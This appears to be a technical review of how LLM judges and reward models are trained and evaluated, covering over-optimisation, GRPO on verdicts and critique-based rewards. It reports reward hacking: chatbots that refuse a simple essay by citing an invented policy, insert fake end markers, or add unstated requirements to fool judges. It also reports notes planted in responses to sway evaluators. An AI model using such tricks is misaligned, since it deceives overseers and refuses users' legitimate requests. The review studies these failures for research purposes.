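Developers fit the reward model to recorded human choices, which is the central objection to treating reward modelling as an escape from imitation. Christiano and colleagues call this step supervised learning, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it is ordinary logistic regression. Reinforcement learning begins only afterwards and trains the summariser.

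SFT of a judge that outputs only A or B also amounts to logistic regression. A reward model therefore differs only in that it must score each response separately and subtract one score from the other.

That constraint removes any effect of presentation order and makes ranking cheap, since 16 candidates take 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. It also rules out some patterns of preference. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C:

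- The person who cares about accuracy ranks them A, B, C.
- The person who cares about brevity ranks them B, C, A.
- The person who cares about friendliness ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose three raters compare responses A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, although the winner of each pair received 67% of the votes. Swamy and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, and suggest research on models that compare responses directly. A judge that imitates pairwise verdicts is one such model, so imitation has a slight advantage here. The advantage may not matter much in practice, because anyone who needs a single winner still has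 to break the cycle.

A score also doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer "4" to the essay on the band because it is correct, and 40% prefer the essay because it explains itself. The reward model fits this split with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would learn the same gap if everyone had the same priorities but found the choice close and picked "4" 60% of the time. If the next users are students who mostly want explanations, the preference should reverse in the first case and might not change in the second. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the score gap or from a judge's verdict probability of 60%.

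Unlike a judge that writes critiques, a scalar model has no room to work through intermediate steps. This may partly explain why Con-J was less affected by planted biases than a scalar model trained on the same labels.

### Current results on RewardBench 2

If writing out a judgment matters, judges that return only a number or a choice should do worse. A recent comparison on RewardBench 2 tests this indirectly. In the benchmark's usual format, a judge picks the best of four responses to a prompt, so guessing scores 25%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares generative judges with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass. Decision models differ from conventional scalar reward models, but neither can reason in writing. The table shows some results from a sample of 300 prompts.

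| Judge | Writes out its reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 87.8% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | No | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | No | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 72.3% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | No | 57.3% |

With 300 prompts, each figure could easily be off by two points or more, so the top three are effectively tied. A judge can therefore do very well on this benchmark without writing anything. But reasoning added almost 13 points to the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On another benchmark, the same model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment when it reasoned, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

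The comparison doesn't show whether learning a reward works better than imitation, because Subramanian did not control how the judges had been trained. Judges may also score higher on the benchmark by using the length shortcut that Mukherjee and Sitaram found in their version of it.

A judge that is accurate on fixed responses can still be manipulated. Subramanian took response pairs from two other benchmarks and added a note to the evaluator at the end of each wrong response. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of those of Mercury-Decide, a decision model that had scored 84.0% on RewardBench 2. This vulnerability matters most when the judge supplies a reward, because the model being trained can learn such tricks without anyone intending it.

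### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them. Early in training, responses that score higher are mostly better. As training continues, increases in the score come more and more from the reward model's mistakes, and the quality of responses can fall while their score still rises.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, optimising some much more heavily than others. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

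Measuring the effect in detail with people would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scored the responses that the proxies rewarded. Its scores stood in for true quality. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point. If a model initially spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses and training makes it always give the same one, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

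For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for illustration, the true gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4 nats. By 55 nats it has fallen back to zero.

Larger policies (the models being trained) gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised about as much and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. Penalising divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

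*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model. Quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, again rose and then fell, and the same formula fitted the results well. Correcting for length during training did not relieve over-optimisation in this study and may have made it worse.

The most recent measurements show how the limit depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

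s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.26 standard deviations, and allowing more than 5.3 nats of divergence can't raise that ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling rises to 3.90. Ten times as many labels therefore buy about 20% more improvement.

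The experiments closely matched this pattern, and the fitted law explained 97% to 99% of the variance. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses that weren't compared. This is a strong simplification, because a reward model is meant to generalise to those responses. The experiments also used another model's assessment as the "true" quality.

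Within that theory, the ceiling applies to any evaluator trained on the comparisons, including an SFT judge. Over-optimisation is therefore a reason to be careful with any fixed evaluator that supplies rewards, but it gives little reason to prefer one way of fitting the labels over another.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

How developers turn labels into scores can still affect how well those scores generalise. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which is β times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO generalises as well as learning an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward was less accurate than an explicit one on unfamiliar data.

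To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and loss (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). The table shows the reward models' average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
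| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did about as well or clearly better, so explicit rewards don't always generalise better.

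Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit model's reliance on individual tokens. An explicit model scores its internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words. Raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of a reply lowers the probability of "Sure", even though they mean the same thing. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four replies that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

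This finding doesn't mean that judges trained with DPO generalise poorly, because users of Con-J or SFR-Judge read the judge's written verdict, not the probability it would give to the responses. Razin and colleagues also tested a generative evaluator, which scores a response by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. Their main conclusions about explicit models held for it too. A judge that outputs only a verdict works in much the same way, so it probably belongs with the explicit models in this comparison.

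### Why a detour through a reward can help

Swamy and colleagues ask why anyone should train a reward model before training a policy, when both learn from the same labels. They prove that in the ideal case, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and both stages of training find the exact optimum, reinforcement learning on the learned reward gives the same policy as fitting the labels directly. Neither the reward model nor new samples from the policy can add information about people's preferences.

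Training a separate reward model helped in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained summarisers with DPO on human comparisons, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting point. They then used the reward model to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran another round of DPO on the best and worst. Judged by GPT-4o, these summarisers had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than those trained on the human comparisons alone, and the gap was similar for every amount of data they tried.

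Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Training first finds a simple reward, then searches only among policies that do well on it. If so, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as checking. With two-word summaries, the gain was at most about one point. It also disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, since any model that had learned enough to check the overlap could reproduce the reference. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples just make optimisation easier. The tests are well chosen, but they all involve summarisation with one family of fairly small models.

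Razin and colleagues show that the difficulty of generating good responses can't be the general reason why implicit reward models rank responses worse than explicit ones. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. The implicit models told valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones (98.0%), yet could not produce a single valid cycle. They accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why policies trained on an explicit reward write better responses.

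Neither group trained a judge to write critiques, but Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis implies that reinforcement learning might help such a judge considerably, because writing a critique that leads to the right verdict is much harder than checking the verdict against the label. The label already supplies the reward, so the developer would not need to learn one. A judge that outputs only A or B is more like the two-word summariser, so learning a reward over its verdicts and then optimising that reward should add little.

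## Reinforcement learning on the judge's own verdicts

Reinforcement learning can reward the judge directly for verdicts that match a preference label. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each judgment against others the judge wrote for the same input.

### One group, step by step

Suppose a judge evaluates the album pair eight times, with some randomness in the sampling. It chooses the correct "4" six times and the essay twice.

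1. Each right verdict earns a reward of 1 and each wrong verdict earns 0, so the group averages 0.75.
2. Subtracting this average gives each judgment its advantage, which is +0.25 for the right ones and −0.75 for the wrong ones.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.43) scales the advantages to +0.58 and −1.73.
4. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the right judgments and pushes down that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move any token.
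5. The updated judge writes new judgments of other pairs, and the cycle repeats.

If only two of the eight had been right, the advantages before scaling would have been +0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the rest, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all eight agree, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

Unlike SFT or DPO, reinforcement learning trains the judge on text it generates as training proceeds. If the judge starts to miscount the band's albums, it loses reward whenever a miscount leads to the wrong verdict. This training requires only a label for the correct verdict, not a teacher's critique. However, the judge can learn only from critiques it can already write, and a correct verdict earns full reward even when the critique is unsound.

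Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a judge's own correct judgments amounts to one round of reinforcement learning without the penalty for incorrect ones, so comparing the two helps show what reinforcement learning adds.

### Pairs that teach nothing

If a judge is right with probability p on a pair, the chance that eight independent judgments all agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 0.5, 10% when p is 0.75 and 66% when p is 0.95. As a judge improves, more of its training pairs stop being useful.

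*JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It trains judges to choose between candidate programs, with labels from unit tests. On easy programming problems, an untrained judge with 1.7 billion parameters got all eight verdicts right or all eight wrong on 38% of the training samples. The share was 64% for a judge with 4 billion parameters and 70% for one with 8 billion. In its own training, *JURIST* gives such groups a small fixed advantage instead of zero. *RightDiff* avoided the problem by dropping pairs that its judge nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

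Qin and colleagues also show that GRPO's average update to the log-odds of a right verdict on a pair is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. GRPO can learn to judge a pair correctly only if the group of sampled judgments includes a right one, and if p is 0.01, a group of eight contains one only 8% of the time. DPO can learn even from a pair that the judge always gets wrong, as long as someone supplies a right judgment, which is what Con-J's hints were for.

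### Direct comparisons with imitation

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on JudgeLM's 100,000 examples, which carry GPT-4's scores. They trained one with SFT and the other with GRPO, using a reward for ranking the two responses correctly and smaller rewards for matching GPT-4's scores and following the format. On JudgeLM's test, the SFT version had an F1 score of 83.1 and the GRPO version 84.7. On PandaLM, which has human labels, the SFT version scored 68.0 and the GRPO version 75.1.

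The larger gain on PandaLM suggests that the GRPO judge had learned something less specific to GPT-4's labels. However, JudgeLM's recorded judgments put the scores before the reasons, while the GRPO judge had to reason first. If the SFT judge kept the recorded format, some of the gain could come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the training method. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning made them significantly better judges, especially in domains that require it, such as mathematics.

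Chen, Hu and colleagues also argue that SFT helps least where judging requires the most reasoning. Their evidence is a downward trend across five subject areas (R² = 0.53), but with five points, a fit at least that good would occur by chance about one time in six. A second plot shows GRPO's advantage growing with the need for reasoning, with a much tighter fit (R² = 0.95), but the paper describes the baseline in that plot as the SFT judge in one place and as the untrained model in another. The improvement did not come from longer reasoning, since F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 71.3 when they added a small reward for exceeding 120 tokens.

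*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to see what reasoning and reinforcement learning each contribute. Its judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 critiques that stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote to justify a known label. It then trains with GRPO on a much larger set of preference labels. The judge classifies each question as reasoning or chat. It solves reasoning questions itself before judging, and writes a weighted rubric for chat questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version on three benchmarks.

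| Training | Data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts | About 9,000 examples | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| SFT on critiques | About 9,000 examples | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| SFT on verdicts | Full | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| SFT on critiques, then on verdicts | Full | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| SFT on critiques, then GRPO | Full | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

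Imitating 9,000 critiques worked better than imitating the verdicts for the full dataset. GRPO then added 2.0 points, but some of that gain may come from the extra pairs, because GRPO had several times as much data as the critique stage and the comparison doesn't include a judge that imitated critiques for the full dataset.

GRPO without the critique stage did less well, reaching 90.8% on RewardBench, level with SFT on verdicts. Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate what it lacked with an example from a smaller model. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one response is a bare list that includes a doubtful item about red or yellow skin lesions. The judge trained by GRPO alone preferred this list for being well organised and comprehensive. The judge that had also imitated critiques gave accuracy the highest weight in its rubric and chose the other response, though its critique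 also wrongly objected to "vision loss", which the disease can cause.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, come closest to comparing the two methods on equal terms. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. It writes its own principles for each question, applies them in a critique and then scores every response from 1 to 10. The first training stage is SFT on sampled critiques whose scores agreed with the labels, and the second is GRPO. Average results on four benchmarks were:

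- neither stage, only general instruction tuning: 66.1%
- SFT on filtered critiques: 68.8%
- GRPO without the filtered critiques: 68.7%
- both: 69.9%

Here imitation and reinforcement learning worked equally well alone, and combining them worked slightly better. Adding GRPO to SFT helped more when the judge voted over several judgments. With one randomly sampled judgment per question, the judge trained with both stages scored 67.9% and the one trained with SFT alone scored 67.8%. With the scores from eight judgments summed, they reached 70.6% and 69.3%. GRPO may have made the judge's mistakes vary more between attempts, so that more of them cancelled out.

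Some of the filtered critiques came from prompts that revealed the correct winner, as Con-J's hints do. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that these critiques sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out these critiques lowered the score by 0.8 points, while leaving out the ones written without a hint lowered it by 1.4.

J1 allows a good comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO, but not with SFT. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO. On PPE, a large benchmark of human preferences and checkable answers, J1 scored 59.8% against EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% against 67.9% at 70 billion. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner was slightly ahead. The nearest SFT model tested is a Llama that DeepSeek trained for general reasoning, not specifically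 for judging, on 800,000 reasoning texts from its R1 model. J1 beat the 70-billion-parameter version by 14 points on JudgeBench, but by only 0.2 on PPE's human preferences.

Reinforcement learning also lets developers reward properties that no single recorded judgment has. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the 8-billion-parameter judge only when it was right in both orders of presentation. Its single-order accuracy on PPE's checkable answers barely changed (from 59.2% to 58.4%), but the share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%.

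Another of their experiments suggests how noisy these comparisons are. Changing the reward for a wrong verdict from zero to a negative number should make almost no difference, because GRPO's scaling removes any constant shift or stretch in the rewards. Yet after this change, the judge gained 2.9 points on JudgeBench and lost 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. Gaps of a few points on benchmarks of that size are therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

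JURIST's results are similarly close. Its judge compares programs two at a time and picks the one with the most votes. On 131 recent programming problems, picking at random solves 76.0% and a perfect judge would solve 87.0%. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached 79.9%, and a supervised warm-up raised that to 82.4%. GRPO then raised it to 83.2%, a gain of about one problem.

Qin and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with three preference optimisation methods. DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, both reached 81.7%. KTO, which learns from judgments marked good or bad without pairing them, reached 83.2%, a difference of two problems. These scores can't be compared with GRPO's because GRPO was used on a different model.

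Choosing the data helped at least as much as choosing the loss. The training problems were older and easier than the test problems, and their candidate programs came from weaker models. Qin and colleagues set aside a small set of newer problems with programs from stronger models, and gave a training example more weight when learning from it also lowered the loss on that set. This raised the GRPO judge from 83.2% to 84.4%. Simply adding the newer problems to the training data did not help. The reported margins of error measure variation across repeated samples from a trained judge, not across training runs.

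### Solving a problem and misjudging the answers

Rewarding a judge's verdicts doesn't necessarily teach it to use what it knows. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model chose the wrong one of two answers to a problem it could solve when asked directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 37.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2). The model solved this correctly on its own. As a judge, it accepted an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and criticised the correct answer for not following from the transformation.

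Sun and colleagues then trained the model to write its own solution before judging. Half the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. For questions without a definite answer, a separate scalar reward model scored the solution.

| Reward | Solved problems misjudged | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
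| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Solution and verdict | 21.1% | 65.5% |

The usual verdict reward closed less than half as much of the gap as the combined reward did. Rewarding solutions alone made the judge worse, so being able to solve problems was not enough either. The combined reward needs an answer key or a second model, so it uses more information than a preference label contains. Developers with an answer key could also keep only the critiques that contain the right solution and use them for SFT, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

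### Does imitation memorise?

Chen, Li and colleagues justify the GRPO stage of RM-R1 by citing *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues that compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The title has become a slogan, but the evidence from judges supports only part of its claim.

JudgeLRM fits the slogan best, because GRPO's advantage was much larger on the test that was less like the training data. RM-R1's scores support the slogan for verdicts but not for critiques. Expanding SFT on verdicts from 9,000 examples to the full dataset raised accuracy by 2.1 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 1.0 on RMB, which is consistent with narrow learning. But SFT on 9,000 critiques scored 5.1 points higher on RMB than SFT on the same number of verdicts, and GRPO added only 1.0 more. On DeepSeek-GRM's benchmarks, SFT on filtered critiques did as well as GRPO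 alone.

Singh and colleagues found that the performance of SFT judges dropped less on new questions, which also counts against a simple version of the slogan, although those judges performed less well to begin with. Training a judge to copy critiques seems to generalize better than training it to copy verdicts alone, perhaps because the judge has to reproduce an argument about the particular responses.

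### When other models train against the judge

All the scores so far come from fixed sets of responses, and judges that score similarly on such tests can differ greatly in use. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten judges pick the best of ten responses from one model, and measured how much of the possible improvement over the model's default response each judge achieved. Skywork-Critic's 8-billion-parameter version trails its 70-billion-parameter version by only about four points on RewardBench, but it achieved 4% of the possible improvement, compared with 18% for the larger one. RewardBench often pairs responses from different models, so a judge can sometimes tell the better one by its style. Responses from a single model offer fewer such clues.

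Using a judge as a reward is a harder test still. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study by researchers at Meta and Yale, ran the whole process under controlled conditions. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. These scores supplied about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges of two kinds:

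- Non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to output the score alone.
- Reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, then trained with GRPO. Their reward fell with the squared distance from the gold score, so a judge that gave 7 instead of 9 still earned 0.95 out of 1.

The researchers then used each judge to train chatbots with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples, and how the chatbots trained with that judge turned out. Agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

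| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement did not predict collapse. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to one, while the judge with the lowest did not. Every judge, including the three whose chatbots collapsed, eventually gave its own chatbots close to the maximum score. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

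Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning distinguished the successful judges from the rest. GRPO helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. Judges that imitated reasoning averaging 43 tokens produced weaker chatbots than those that imitated about 200 tokens, and on average both produced weaker chatbots than judges that imitated nearly 1,000.

However, the chatbots that kept improving according to the gold judge were not giving better answers. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a Llama chatbot trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same trick in all of them. For instance, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the chatbot refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as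 correct, and made up a policy that forbade exactly this kind of essay.

The gold judge kept rewarding this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with different questions and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, the Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, a chatbot trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. One of that chatbot's methods was to add requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and marked down the other response for missing them. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

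A likely explanation for the table is that the reasoning judges copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses. A chatbot that learned to fool a reasoning judge therefore also fooled the gold judge, whereas the tricks that worked on the other judges worked only on them. If so, the reasoning judges imitated the gold judge well, and the problem was that the gold judge itself could be fooled. The same limit applies to any experiment that uses a model's score in place of true quality, including the study of over-optimisation by Gao and colleagues.

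A fixed test would rarely reveal such a weakness. If one ordinary response in 10,000 contained the trick, a test with 738 examples would have a 7% chance of including at least one. The chatbots wrote more than a million responses during training, and every success made the next one more likely. Before relying on a judge as a reward, a developer therefore needs to train a model against it and have people read what that model writes.

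## Supervising the reasons with human critiques and rubrics

A judge that is rewarded only for its verdict gets full credit for choosing "4" over the essay in the album pair, even if its critique only praises "4" for being short. In early 2026, three groups measured how often judges reach the right verdict for poor reasons, and all found that this was common. They then also rewarded judges for good reasons by comparing the judges' critiques with reference explanations, many based on what people had written.

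### How often the reasons are wrong

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave each response pair a reference critique and used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the judge's critique had found the same decisive difference. For example, if the reference identified a calculation error and the judge's critique focused on tone, the judge's critique failed. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of correct verdicts whose critiques failed, on three sets of preferences.

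| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Failed, HelpSteer3 | Failed, RewardBench 2 | Failed, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| RRM-32B, a specialised judge | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
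| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

These judges are almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, but their critiques differ greatly. Rewarding only verdicts made the 14-billion-parameter judge's critiques worse on all three sets. It changed an 8-billion-parameter judge's critique scores by at most about two points, sometimes for the better.

If sound critiques always led to the right verdict, these figures would imply that RRM-32B still reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3 about 64% of the time when its critique was unsound. That is better than guessing, and suggests that the model used a shortcut that fits the labels. GPT-5 would usually have chosen the wrong response when its critique was unsound, reaching the right verdict only 27% of the time.

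The difference mattered when the judges supplied rewards. Lai and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter chatbot with rewards from the untrained Qwen3-14B and another with rewards from RRM-32B. The first kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the second collapsed even though its reward rose steadily. Across about seven judges, the chatbots' average performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy alone. That is a small sample, and several of the judges came from the same base models.

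Estimates of how often reasons are wrong depend heavily on the test. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the main arguments in judges' critiques with those in human explanations. On HelpSteer3, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, about twice the figure in the table. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare on mathematics problems, because a model is much less likely to guess correctly when there are more than two possible answers.

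Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split each human explanation into three to seven separate reasons, had model judges list their five best reasons, and let each listed reason match at most one human reason. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Response A leaves out the game's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly chose Response B, but its reasons included B's emojis and a heading that announced the ads were under 100 characters. None of its reasons matched the four that humans gave. The larger o3 checked the lengths, noticed the missing name and matched three of the four human reasons.

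Wang, Liu and colleagues call such cases "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in order to hide different goals, and nothing in their evidence suggests this. In their training experiments, however, critiques got worse when the reward depended only on the verdict. The share of human reasons that one judge recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

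### Where the human critiques come from

All three groups trained on human explanations from the same source, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 40,476 response pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people independently compared each pair, rated how much better one response was, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience. Participants could search the internet but not use language models.

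The annotators agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because the researchers kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The data therefore contain few explanations of cases on which people strongly disagreed. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the explanations cannot cover kinds of mistakes that only newer models make.

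A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), contains written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators, along with responses that people edited to act on that feedback. Few other preference datasets include human explanations. Li and colleagues drew the 60,000 training pairs for *EnGRICH* from 11 sources, but all 12,000 human critiques came from HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Copying a critique, comparing with it, or checking against it

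Suppose an annotator wrote of the album pair, "B gets the total wrong. A is short but correct." A developer could use this in three ways:

- **Imitation.** SFT raises the probability of those exact words, given the question and the two responses.
- **Similarity.** The judge writes its own critique, and another model measures how well its arguments match the annotator's. "Two plus two is four, so six can't be right" earns credit even though it shares almost no words with the original.
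- **A rubric.** A model turns the human critique into a list of points, such as "Response B's total of six is wrong" and "Response A's total of four is correct". A verifier then checks whether the judge's critique covers each one.

A rubric shows which point the judge missed, whereas a similarity score shows only how much the judge's critique differs from the human one. Developers can also train a model to write rubrics for pairs that have no human critique.

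The methods that reward critiques differ mainly in how they treat a correct verdict with a bad critique. In the table, RC-GRPO is from Wang, Liu and colleagues, RM-NLHF is from Wang, Wang and colleagues, and λ is the weight given to the critique.

| Judgment | Verdict reward | R-Align | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good critique | 1 | 1 | up to 1 | 1 + λ | up to 1 + λ |
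| Right verdict, bad critique | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of them rewards a good critique that ends in the wrong verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. In RM-NLHF, rewarding critiques after wrong verdicts as well lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 62.8%. Dropping the critique reward entirely lowered it to 61.6%. (The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

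RC-GRPO's reported gains are larger. With the same data and training procedure, adding the reward for reasons raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's score from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The improvement in the judge's reasons transferred less well. In the experiment where training on verdicts alone had reduced the share of human reasons recovered, the combined reward raised that share from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, where other annotators supplied the reasons.

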